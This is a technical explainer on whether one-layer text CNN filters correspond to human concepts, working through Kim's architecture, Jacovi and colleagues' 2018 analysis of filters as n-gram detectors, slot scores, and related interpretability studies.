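# Whether neural network features match human concepts, and how far explanations of text CNN filters can be trusted

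## Text CNN filters and what it means for one to stand for a concept

A convolutional neural network (CNN) for text sorts texts into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, by scoring every short run of words in them. Like any neural network, it does a series of simple calculations using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels, so nobody decides what a particular weight is for. People who want to know what a trained network has learned therefore often take its parts one at a time and name each in ordinary language, such as "detects praise" or "detects negation".

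The habit of naming neurons after concepts is older than text CNNs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, traces it to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over many neurons, with single neurons encoding interpretable features of it. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized what an image network had learned and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Others then found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length in networks that process text word by word or letter by letter. This work was mostly manual, with someone looking at a neuron and reporting what it seemed to be for. Researchers still dispute whether such names describe what a network computes or come from the way people look at it. The one-layer text CNN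 is good for studying this question because its whole computation can be written in four lines.

### The computation, step by step

The standard version comes from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014). The notation below follows *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018), with Kim's constant added in the last line.

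Each word of the text becomes a word vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and words that occur in similar company get similar lists. Kim took vectors of 300 numbers that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. A window of $\ell$ words then slides along the text one word at a time. A sequence of $n$ adjacent words is an n-gram, so each stop of the window yields one n-gram with $n = \ell$, and the network joins its word vectors end to end:

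$$\mathbf{u}_i = [\mathbf{w}_i; \dots; \mathbf{w}_{i+\ell-1}]$$

A filter $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a block of $d \times \ell$ learned weights. It scores every n-gram with a dot product, which multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in the n-gram's vector representation and adds up the results.

$$F_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle$$

This sum splits into one part for each word in the window, called the slot score of that word's position.

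Max-pooling keeps only the filter's highest score over the whole text, and the function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

$$p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i F_{ij}\right)$$

A last, linear layer multiplies the pooled scores by a table of weights $W$, with one row per class and one column per filter, and adds a constant for each class:

$$\mathbf{o} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b})$$

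Softmax exponentiates the class totals and divides by their sum, which gives probabilities. Only the differences between the totals matter to it.

Kim applies ReLU before pooling and Jacovi and colleagues apply it after, but ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the result is the same. Kim also adds a constant to each filter's scores, which shifts them all equally and so cannot change which n-gram scores highest. Kim's network has 100 filters for each of three widths (three, four and five words), so it reduces a text of any length to 300 numbers, which are the last layer's only input. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, say that one drawback of max-pooling is that it loses how often a phrase occurred and in what order the phrases came. Their network keeps several top scores per filter.

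In this example with invented numbers, two filters with a window of two words are applied to the sentence "a very good film". The word vectors are (0, 1) for *a*, (1, 1) for *very*, (3, 1) for *good* and (0, 2) for *film*. Filter A has weights (1, 0) for the first slot and (2, 0) for the second, and filter B has (1, 0) and (0, −3). For "very good", A's slot scores are 1 and 6, and B's are 1 and −3.

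| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| "a very" | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| "very good" | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| "good film" | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| after max-pooling | 7 | −2 |
| after ReLU | 7 | 0 |

Suppose the last layer gives A a weight of 0.5 for both classes, gives B a weight of 0 for "favourable" and 1 for "unfavourable", and adds a constant of 1 to "favourable". The totals are 4.5 for "favourable" and 3.5 for "unfavourable", and softmax turns that difference of 1 into a 73% probability that the review is favourable.

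### Filters as detectors of n-grams

On the usual reading, each filter detects one family of n-grams, pooling picks out the n-grams that matter, and the last layer classifies the text from those. In the spring of 2014, Kalchbrenner and colleagues described a trained filter as a "linguistic feature detector" for a specific class of n-grams. They ranked all the seven-word sequences in their validation and test data by how strongly each of 288 detectors responded, and printed the top five for four of the detectors, under the headings "positive", "negative", "not" and "too". A few months later, Kim wrote that max-pooling was meant to capture the most important feature, meaning the one with the highest value. Yoav Goldberg's *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) then spread this reading widely enough that Jacovi and colleagues called it "common wisdom" three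 years later, when they tested it and found that it needed correcting.

In the primer, the hope is that each filter will "ideally" specialise in one sort of predictor, and that pooling will then pick the most important predictor of each sort. Kim equates importance with a high score, which is also a design idea. Kim's experiments measure accuracy, and the network beat the best earlier results on four of seven tasks. A network could reach high accuracy even if its filters specialised in nothing a person would recognise.

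One part of this reading, that a filter responds to families of n-grams, follows from the arithmetic. Goldberg's primer motivates the design with the sentence "it was not good, it was actually quite bad". A classifier that simply adds up word vectors gives the same score to this sentence and to the one with *good* and *bad* exchanged. Treating each word pair as a separate symbol would fix this, but then nothing learned about "quite good" would apply to "very good". A filter over word vectors takes local word order into account and still lets what is learned about one n-gram apply to similar ones. If two words have vectors that differ by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, replacing one with the other in one slot changes the filter's score by the dot product of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ with that slot's weights, which is small when $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is small.

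The word vectors strongly affect which words a filter responds to in similar ways. In the vectors Kim started from, the nearest neighbour of *bad* was *good*, presumably because the two words fit the same places in a sentence. After Kim let training adjust the vectors for a sentiment task, the nearest neighbour became *terrible*.

Far larger models overtook text CNNs long ago, but text CNNs are small and fast, and engineers still build them. *Towards Intelligent Legal Document Analysis* (2026) uses one to sort case-law texts, and *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture* (2026) uses one to assign customs codes to short product descriptions. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) uses one to screen the reasoning that a language model writes during its own training. In an experiment for *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), the language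 model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a text CNN's weights directly from four class names and a word list, and the resulting network sorted news articles with 83.9% accuracy.

### What "this filter detects praise" can mean

Suppose someone ranks phrases by their score on filter A, finds "very good" at the top and labels the filter "detects praise". This label can mean three different things.

- **Response:** praise excites the filter, so texts that contain it get a high score.
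- **Use:** the network relies on this score when it decides.
- **Match:** what the filter marks off coincides with the human concept, so that it responds to praise in general and to nothing else.

A concept here is a category that people can name and apply consistently to new cases. The response claim is true for filter A because "very good" scores 7.

If the sentence becomes "a very bad film" and *bad* has the vector (3, −1), close to that of *good*, then "very bad" also scores 7, because filter A puts no weight on the second number, the only one in which the two words differ. A therefore detects something like emphatic opinion in either direction, and the match claim is false. The use claim is also false, because A adds 3.5 to the totals for both "favourable" and "unfavourable", and softmax responds only to the difference between them. An ablation removes a unit's contribution and measures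 how the output changes. Ablating A changes nothing, and the good film stays at 73%. Training is unlikely to produce exactly equal weights, but nearly equal weights would have nearly the same effect, and a list of top phrases would not show them.

On "very bad", filter B scores 1 + 3 = 4, which brings the totals to 4.5 and 7.5, and the network calls the review unfavourable with 95% probability. Without B, it would call the same review favourable with 73% probability. The label "detects criticism" would therefore correctly describe B's response and how the network uses it, but B still wouldn't match the human concept of criticism. If *not* has the vector (1, 0), "not good" scores 1 − 3 = −2, the same as "very good", so the filter's output is zero even though the phrase is plainly critical.

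*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same separation with two tests for neurons in a language model. The observational test treats an explanation as a set of strings and checks whether the neuron activates on all of them and on no others, which covers both response and match. The intervention test measures use, on a task that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is". It replaces the neuron's value with the value it has when the input contains a different year, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Both tests are needed because a network can encode a concept without using it.

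In practice, much of the field uses a looser standard, under which a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept (*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). This tests whether the neuron responds to the concept and, within the test data, whether its response matches the concept, but not whether the network uses that response. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) objects that a component's effect on the output is as much a part of its role as the inputs that activate it. The criteria that *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes from the philosopher Harding also include use. A pattern of activity must carry information about something, and the system must use that information for its task. Neither condition requires the information to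 be about a category that people have a word for, so a network could meet both and match no human concept.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are, from lowest to highest, association, intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. A label that predicts when a unit activates is an association. Switching the unit off is an intervention, and it supports a conclusion about the conditions tested, which may not hold for new ones. The text CNN is easier to analyze than a network with many layers because only one multiplication separates its pooled scores from its class totals, so a filter's effect on the totals can be read directly from $W$. The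 weights in A's column are equal, so A adds the same amount to every class total and cannot affect the choice of class on any text, tested or not.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping an explanation's plausibility strictly separate from its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it describes what the network actually computes, and it can easily be one without the other. "Detects praise" is a plausible label for filter A because "very good" heads the filter's list, but it is unfaithful as a label for how the network decides. A faithful description would be that A adds equal amounts to both classes whenever an emphatic adjective appears, though this is a less appealing label.

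Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst kind to give. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

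Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness. It measures plausibility, and people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For filters, this is right about use and mostly right about response. Testing match does need human judgement, because it compares the filter with a human concept, and somebody has to decide which phrases are praise. It seems sensible to have people sort phrases without knowing the filter's scores, and not to ask them whether the label looks good. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and the useful question is how often and on which ones.

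An explanation can also fail because of how someone obtained it. If the person who labelled filter A had ranked phrases from a collection of fan letters, every top phrase would have been praise, and the filter would have looked far more specific than it is. Such a finding is an artefact, meaning that the explanation method or the data produced it, not anything the network learned. One way to catch artefacts is to run the same method on a null model, a comparison system known to lack the learned mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. If the method finds praise detectors there too, finding them in the trained network is little evidence that training produced them.

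### When one unit does not carry one concept

A unit is any single number inside a network that people give a meaning to, such as a filter or a language model's neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. It can be represented by one unit or by a direction, which is a particular mixture of many units' values. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" in a purely geometrical sense and require further evidence to determine whether a given feature means anything to people.

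A unit may not correspond to a single feature. It is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Fifty filters allow only fifty directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles, with some interference when several are active together. If a network stores features this way, even a carefully chosen name for a single unit will be wrong or incomplete.

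Researchers have two main tools for studying features that no single unit holds. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as sentiment, from the network's activations. Its success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, so this is again a finding about association. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without a chosen property to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each of its units, called latents, stands for one such direction. Researchers hope that latents are easier to name than neurons. As Joshi and colleagues point out, the training itself secures a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well. It does not establish that this description is the only one.

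An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives. In the collection of fan letters, "praise" and "emphatic opinion" predict the same scores for filter A, and adding more fan letters won't distinguish them. The filter's score on "very bad" would, because the phrase is emphatic but isn't praise.

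## Reading a filter from its weights

A filter's response to an n-gram depends only on the filter's weights and the word vectors, so anyone who has both can compute its response to every phrase the vocabulary allows, including phrases nobody has written. Jacovi and colleagues used this in 2018 to test whether filters work as n-gram detectors.

They trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, using three evenly balanced collections. MR contains about 10,000 sentences and snippets from film reviews, Elec contains 225,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and Yelp contains 598,000 reviews of businesses. The 50-number word vectors came from GloVe, a set that other researchers had computed from Wikipedia and news text, and training then adjusted them. The windows were two, three or four words wide, and the networks had 10 or 50 filters. Each filter therefore had 100 to 200 weights,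 compared with 900 to 1,500 in Kim's network.

### Which pooled scores matter

Max-pooling keeps one n-gram per filter from every text, even if the text contains nothing that the filter normally scores highly. In one published example, a network with ten filters classifies a review of a product that "sucked" and whose lights "did n't work" (the software splits *didn't* in two). The top n-gram for one filter that supports a negative verdict is "did n't work", which scores 4.83. For one that supports a positive verdict, it is "work overall a", which scores 3.59 and is kept only because nothing else in the review scores higher. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind of n-gram deliberate and the second accidental. Earlier explanations of single predictions listed all the pooled n-grams and so mixed the two.

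To separate them, one first has to know which class a filter supports. This is the class for which the filter has the largest weight in the last layer, called its class identity:

$$c_j = \arg\max_k W_{kj}$$

A filter's class identity can be read directly from its weights, but it doesn't show how much larger the largest weight is. If training changed one of filter A's two equal weights from 0.5 to 0.51, A would gain a class identity but still have almost no influence on any prediction. It would be better to report the difference between the weights along with the class.

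Jacovi and colleagues then assume that each filter has a threshold, above which its pooled score is informative and below which the network could do without it. To find the threshold of filter $j$, they run the network on a set of texts and record two things for each text: the filter's pooled score $p_j$, and whether the network's verdict was the filter's own class. The purity of a threshold $t$ is the share of agreeing verdicts among the texts that reach it:

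$$\text{purity}(j,t) = \frac{\#\{\text{texts with } p_j \ge t \text{ and verdict } c_j\}}{\#\{\text{texts with } p_j \ge t\}}$$

Suppose eight reviews have pooled scores of 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a filter that supports "unfavourable", and the network calls the reviews scoring 1, 4, 5 and 6 unfavourable. With a threshold of 0, purity is 4/8, or 0.5. A threshold of 1 gives 4/6, a threshold of 2 gives 3/5, and a threshold of 3 gives 3/4. Jacovi and colleagues take the lowest threshold that reaches a chosen purity, and found by experiment that 0.75 works well. In this example, that threshold is 3, and half of the pooled scores fall below it.

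Jacovi and colleagues tested the assumption by setting every pooled score below its filter's threshold to zero. On MR, with a purity of 0.75, this discarded about 44% of the pooled scores, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on Elec were similar. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores without reducing accuracy, and they conclude that it was not useful to the network.

This is good evidence that the network can do without many low pooled scores, because the test removes them. It is weaker evidence for the thresholds, because zeroing the lowest 44% of each filter's pooled scores might have worked just as well, and the study does not compare the two. Overall accuracy can also stay level while individual predictions change in both directions. And the threshold is hardly meaningful for the filter that kept only 0.01% of its scores. MR has about 10,000 texts and each text gives a filter one pooled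 score, so 0.01% is about one text. If the network puts the highest-scoring text in the filter's class, purity at that score is 100%, whatever the filter responds to.

Purity measures the correlation between a filter's score and its own network's verdict. Part of this correlation is built in, because a filter's class identity is defined as the class its score pushes the verdict towards. In a network with ten filters, a high score will often coincide with that verdict because it helped to cause it. Purity also doesn't depend on whether the verdict is correct. If the network classifies sarcasm as praise, a filter that responds to sarcastic phrases gets high purity as a supporter of the positive class. Since the classes are balanced, a filter unrelated to the verdict would have a purity of about 0.5. The study has no comparison with random filters, so it's unclear how much of the difference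 between 0.5 and 0.75 comes from what the filters learned. A last layer trained on top of random filters would also give each of them a class identity, and their scores would also push the verdict towards that class.

Jacovi and colleagues observe that each filter has less influence when a network has more of them. They advise choosing the purity level separately for each network and dataset, because the same level discards more n-grams when there are more filters. The text CNN that Alam and colleagues used in 2026 has 384 filters for each of three widths, 1,152 in all, so a purity of 0.75 would discard more n-grams there than in a network with 50 filters.

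### From n-gram scores to slot scores

The next step, splitting an n-gram's score into slot scores, needs no thresholds and no data. If $\mathbf{f}^{(i)}$ is the block of the filter's weights for slot $i$, the score of an n-gram $\mathbf{u}$ is

$$\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{f} \rangle = \langle \mathbf{w}_1, \mathbf{f}^{(1)} \rangle + \langle \mathbf{w}_2, \mathbf{f}^{(2)} \rangle + \dots + \langle \mathbf{w}_\ell, \mathbf{f}^{(\ell)} \rangle$$

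The split is exact because it only groups the terms of the dot product by word. In a filter trained on Elec, "'m really pleased" has slot scores of 2.59 for *'m*, 1.86 for *really* and 5.05 for *pleased*, for a total of 9.50. The word *not* scores −3.40 in the second slot, so "'m not pleased" totals 2.59 − 3.40 + 5.05 = 4.24. No slot score depends on the words in the other slots, so replacing *really* with *not* lowers the total by 5.26 in every three-word phrase that has *really* in the middle.

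This also means that a filter in a one-layer text CNN can't by itself represent interactions between the words in its window. People understand *not* as reversing the word that follows, so "not pleased" is bad and "not upset" is fairly good. In this filter, *not* lowers the score of both phrases by the same amount. To make the effect of *not* depend on the next word, the network needs other filters or the cut-offs in ReLU and max-pooling.

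A table of three numbers for every word in the vocabulary thus completely describes a filter with three slots. For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the table has 60,000 numbers, which are enough to compute the score of any of the eight trillion possible three-word sequences. The table describes the filter's response faithfully, but it is too large for anyone to take in. Every shorter description must omit something, and most of the study is about what to omit.

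### The best phrases in the data and the best phrases possible

The slots are independent, so the highest-scoring possible n-gram combines the best word in the vocabulary for each slot. Jacovi and colleagues compared these n-grams with the highest-scoring natural ones, meaning those that occur in the data. For one Elec filter, the best natural n-gram is "poorly designed junk" (7.31), and the best possible one is "poorly displaying landfill" (10.28). For another, they are "still working perfect" (6.42) and "saves delight invaluable" (9.00). Averaged over all the filters of the Elec network, the best natural n-grams score 30% less than the best possible ones, and they almost never have the top word in every slot.

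Many of the top words for a slot also don't fit the pattern. In the first slot of the "still working perfect" filter, *crt*, an old type of screen, scores 2.10, higher than *works* or *still*. Jacovi and colleagues explain that if *crt* hardly ever comes before other high-scoring words, pooling rarely selects n-grams that contain it, so training does little to correct its score. A list of the top words in each slot therefore describes the filter's arithmetic correctly but can mislead readers about what the filter does on real text. Such a list can also be used to build strings that activate a filter far beyond its usual range, which Jacovi and colleagues mention as a possible way to fool a classifier.

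They propose two explanations for the gap. A filter may respond to several families of phrases, each relying on different slots, or some slots may rule words out. Both may be true, but a rough calculation shows that chance alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose the slot scores of 20,000 words follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of three slots, and the data contain a million different three-word sequences whose words come together at random. The highest of 20,000 scores lies about 4 standard deviations above the average, so the best possible n-gram scores about 12. The sum of three random slot scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The highest of a million such sums lies about 4.9 times that above the average, at roughly 8.4, which is 30% below 12. With ten million sequences, the gap would be about 24%. Real text is less varied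 because it repeats a few common words, so the gap should be wider.

These assumptions are crude, and the match with the published 30% is partly luck. But even a filter that had learned nothing would show a large gap, because its best possible n-gram is chosen from trillions and its best natural one from millions at most. The claims that a filter detects several families of phrases and that it rules words out therefore need direct evidence.

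### Several phrase families in one filter

The evidence for the phrase families comes from grouping each filter's n-grams by their slot scores. Jacovi and colleagues take the natural n-grams that pass the filter's threshold and treat each one's slot scores as the coordinates of a point, so a window of three words gives three coordinates. They group the points with mean shift, an algorithm that repeatedly moves each point towards the average of its neighbours until it settles where the points are densest. Points that settle in the same place form a cluster.

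One Yelp filter gave two clusters, containing 83% and 17% of its n-grams.

| n-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was super intriguing" | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 |
| "am so grateful" | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 |
| centre of the larger cluster | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.79 | 5.51 |
| "go wrong bringing" | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 |
| "go wrong when" | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 |
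| centre of the smaller cluster | 2.87 | 2.17 | 0.12 | 5.16 |

Most phrases in the larger cluster combine a filler word, an intensifying adverb and a word of praise. The smaller cluster contains phrases beginning with "go wrong", which fit a filter that supports the positive class because Yelp reviewers overwhelmingly write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". A list of the filter's top three or four phrases could easily have missed this smaller cluster.

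After pooling, the last layer receives only the filter's score, so it cannot distinguish the two families. "Was super intriguing" scores 10.01 and "go wrong bringing" scores 9.90. Whether the filter stands for one concept or two depends on what the label is meant to describe. "Supports a positive verdict" covers both families, but "detects praise" fits only the first, since "things go wrong when it's busy" would also score highly. Mislabeling the filter this way matters little on Yelp, where such sentences are rare, but it could matter a great deal in a collection of accident reports.

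Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg write that a filter "can, and often does" detect several families, but they show the clusters of one filter and don't count how many filters split. One well-chosen filter is enough to refute the claim that every filter specialises in one family, but not to show how common the exceptions are. Mean shift doesn't take the number of clusters as an input, but it does take the distance within which two points count as neighbours, and a shorter distance produces more clusters. In the notes to their published code, they hope that the clusters are meaningful but warn that clustering "is not an exact science".

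### Words that lower the score

Jacovi and colleagues test whether slots also rule words out by starting from a filter's top phrases and looking for very similar phrases that score below the threshold, which they call negative n-grams. For the Elec filter above, the negative n-grams closest to "'m really pleased" include "'m really upset" (3.31), "'m really not" (1.96) and "'m not pleased" (4.24). "Is surprisingly good" scores 9.42, but replacing *surprisingly* lowers the score to 3.44 with *probably*, 3.22 with *no*, 2.28 with *only* and 1.70 with *not*.

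A phrase can fall below the threshold because it has lost a high-scoring word or gained one with a negative score. "'m really upset" is missing the word that contributed most of the score. In "'m not pleased", *'m* and *pleased* still contribute 7.64 together, but *not* subtracts 3.40. Jacovi and colleagues are more interested in the second case. To test for it, they leave out the negative slot scores and check whether the rest would pass the threshold. If it would, they count the phrase as one that the filter rejects because of a particular word. They conclude that filters often "actively suppress" negated versions of the phrases they detect.

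The search always returns something, because every slot has a lowest-scoring word. Here it returned *not*, *no*, *only*, *upset* and *disappointed*, which are not a random selection and so are some evidence that the filter learned about negation and disappointment. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to the same search on untrained filters, which may also return coherent word lists because any filter gives similar scores to words with similar vectors.

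A low score also has a limited effect, because max-pooling passes on only the highest score in the text. The *not* in "'m not pleased" stops that phrase from counting as praise, but it can't make the phrase count as criticism, and it has no effect if the review elsewhere contains "is extremely useful". For "not pleased" to count against the product, some filter on the negative side has to respond to it.

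### Where zero lies

The test for suppressed phrases relies on the sign of a slot score, but that sign is a convention. The following argument is not in the 2018 study, though it uses only that study's formulas.

Suppose that two different tables of slot scores, $s$ and $t$, give the same total for every possible n-gram. Replace the word $w$ in the first slot with $w'$ and leave the other slots alone. The total changes by the same amount in both tables, so

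$$s_1(w) - s_1(w') = t_1(w) - t_1(w')$$

This holds for every pair of words, so the two tables can differ in the first slot only by a constant: $t_1(w) = s_1(w) + c_1$ for all $w$. The same goes for the other slots. And because the totals agree,

$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_\ell = 0$$

Conversely, adding a constant to each slot's scores leaves every n-gram's total unchanged if the constants sum to zero. The n-gram scores therefore determine the slot scores only up to such constants. Adding −2, 4 and −2 to the three slots of the Elec filter gives the following:

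| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "'m really pleased", as published | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
| "'m not pleased", as published | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
| "'m really pleased", shifted | 0.59 | 5.86 | 3.05 | 9.50 |
| "'m not pleased", shifted | 0.59 | 0.60 | 3.05 | 4.24 |

In the shifted version, *not* has a positive slot score. The phrase now has no negative slot score to leave out, so it no longer passes the test for a suppressed phrase, even though the filter gives every phrase the same score as before.

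We can compute slot scores directly as dot products of the known weights and word vectors, without inferring them from totals, but a network with different slot scores can give the same output on every text. Suppose we add the same vector $\mathbf{a}$ to every word vector, including the blank that fills up short texts. Every score in slot $i$ then changes by $\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{f}^{(i)} \rangle$, and the n-gram total changes by the sum of these amounts. Lowering the filter's constant, which Kim's version of the network includes, by the same sum restores every total. If the weight blocks of a filter's slots are linearly independent, which is to be expected with three blocks of 50 numbers, we can choose $\mathbf{a}$ to change each slot's scores by any amount we like. Whether *not* scores above or below zero therefore depends on the zero point of the word vectors, which we can move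 without changing the network's output as long as we adjust the constant to match.

Jacovi and colleagues ignore the filter's constant. This is correct for ranking n-grams, but it isn't justified when interpreting the signs of slot scores, because there is no single right way to divide the constant among the slots.

Most of the study's results stay the same when constants are added to the slots. In the second slot, *not* scores 5.26 below *really* and 1.74 below *probably* in either version, and the order of the words within a slot never changes. The 2.5-point difference that Jacovi and colleagues found between the best natural and the best possible n-grams also stays the same. So do the clusters, because adding constants moves all the points by the same distance in the same direction, and mean shift uses only the distances between them.

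Jacovi and colleagues describe the larger Yelp cluster as low-medium-high and the smaller one as high-high-low. These descriptions compare one slot with another, so they can change when a constant is moved between slots. Adding 2 to the first slot and taking 2 from the third changes the centre of the larger cluster to 2.75, 1.97 and 0.79, which runs from high to low. The shift does not change the differences between the clusters within each slot. The smaller cluster still gets 2.12 more than the larger one from the first slot, 0.20 more from the second and 2.67 less from the third.

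We can easily give the sign a meaning by subtracting from each slot score the average score of the words that fill that slot in the data. A negative number then means that the word scores lower than the average word in that position, and adding the same vector to all the word vectors no longer changes the number. By this measure, *not* may well be strongly negative in the Elec filter, but we can't tell from the published numbers because they cover only the most extreme words.

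### Other uses of the same weights

Other researchers have condensed the table of slot scores in different ways. In *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019) express each slot score as a share of the n-gram's total, a method they call convolution attribution. The shares add up to 100% but can be hard to interpret. In "'m not pleased" they would be 61% for *'m*, −80% for *not* and 119% for *pleased*. With the shifted table above, the share for *not* would be +14%. If the total is very close to zero, the shares become huge, and Cheng and colleagues then give every word an equal share.

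Cheng and colleagues next trace each pooled score back to the n-gram it came from and multiply the shares by that score and by the last layer's weights. If the filters have no constants, the total they divided by cancels out, leaving the slot score times the class weight. The 2018 study's slot scores already connect n-gram features with the input words, although Cheng and colleagues write that the study did not do this. They add the steps of carrying the slot scores through to the classes and summing them over all the pooled n-grams.

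Cheng and colleagues' evidence consists of individual cases. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the phrase "how long" accounts for the label "number" on a question about travelling from Earth to Mars. "What is the" also counts slightly towards "number", which they trace to training questions about the acreage of a vineyard and the size of a dog. Tracing attributions to training data is useful for finding misleading examples, but it doesn't test whether the attributions would predict how the network's output changes when the words change.

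Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, tested a reading of the weights more strictly by trying to rebuild the network from it. He trained text CNNs on film reviews, with 500 filters per width, and listed the highest-scoring words for each slot. He replaced every filter with a rule. In one version, a rule applied when a word from each slot's list appeared in order, and in the other, a word from any one of the lists was enough. Each rule voted for the class that its filter supported. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

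| Filter widths | Network | Word needed in every slot | Word needed in any slot | New classifier on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 83.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| 1 to 3 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 85.9 |

For filters that see one word at a time, the word lists do nearly as well as the network. Widening the window raises the network's accuracy by 4.4 points but doesn't improve the accuracy of the rules. Libovický concludes that neither way of reading the wider filters is entirely correct. This is because a filter adds up the scores of its slots, so a very strong word can make up for weak neighbours and a bad word can cancel a good one. "Still working great" scores highly on its filter even though *great* is not among the top seven words for its slot, so a rule that requires a top word in every slot could miss it. "Is not good" contains a word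 of praise, so a rule that requires only one such word could accept it.

Libovický also trained a new classifier on the rules and says that it fully recovers the network's performance. But the classifier falls 1.9 points short with the widest filters, and with single words it beats the original network by 2.8 points, which a faithful copy would not do. Its performance shows that the word lists contain useful information about sentiment, but not that the network used this information in the same way.

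Rules meant to explain a network should be judged by how often they give the same verdict as the network, right or wrong. Even equal accuracy would not show that they agree, because they could be wrong on different reviews. The network with the widest filters is wrong on 12.2% of the reviews and the first set of rules on 18.0%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 5.8% of the reviews, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, to 30.2%, if their mistakes never overlap.

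Rules can match a network much more closely if they refer to pooled filter scores instead of words, as in "filter A scores at least 5 and filter B scores less than 1". The first condition holds if the text contains any n-gram that scores 5 or more on filter A, and the second holds only if the text contains no n-gram that scores 1 or more on filter B. Writing one such rule out in words may therefore take lists of thousands of phrases. Shortening the lists makes the rule readable but brings back the errors of word-based rules.

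About 60% of the words Libovický extracted appear in a published lexicon of positive and negative opinion words. When he labelled these words by the class their filter supports, the labels agreed with the lexicon more than 99% of the time. So for single words, the network's division into good and bad is very close to the human one. The other 40% are not in the lexicon and cannot be checked this way, and one of the printed lists includes *heather* and *pasolini* alongside *boredom*.

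### How much the order of the slots matters

Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, tested how much a network depends on the arrangement of its slots. They trained a network with two layers of filters on film reviews, and it reached 83.2% accuracy. They then copied the first layer's weights into new networks, rearranged and froze them, and retrained the remaining layers. Accuracy fell to 81.4% when the slots were shuffled within each filter and to 78.5% when they were shuffled across all 32 filters. With frozen random weights in the first layer, it was 67.9%.

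Most of the first layer's contribution thus survived the loss of its word order, and even of the grouping of slots into filters. This agrees with Libovický's finding that single words contribute most on film reviews, and it is a reason to be cautious about describing such filters with elaborate phrases. But the later layers could adapt to the shuffled filters, so the original network may still have relied on the order and grouping. Marzban and Crick also removed common function words before training. If they used their software's standard list, which includes *not* and *no*, they removed the words for which order matters most.

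They also rank the whole vocabulary by importance, adding up a word's slot scores over all slots and filters. The sum can be rewritten as the dot product of the word vector with one vector, the total of all the filters' weight blocks:

$$\text{importance}(w) = \sum_j \sum_i \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{f}_j^{(i)} \rangle = \Big\langle \mathbf{w}, \sum_j \sum_i \mathbf{f}_j^{(i)} \Big\rangle$$

The ranking therefore reduces the whole layer to a single direction. A word that scores very high on one filter and very low on another ends up in the middle, and the later layers don't affect the ranking.

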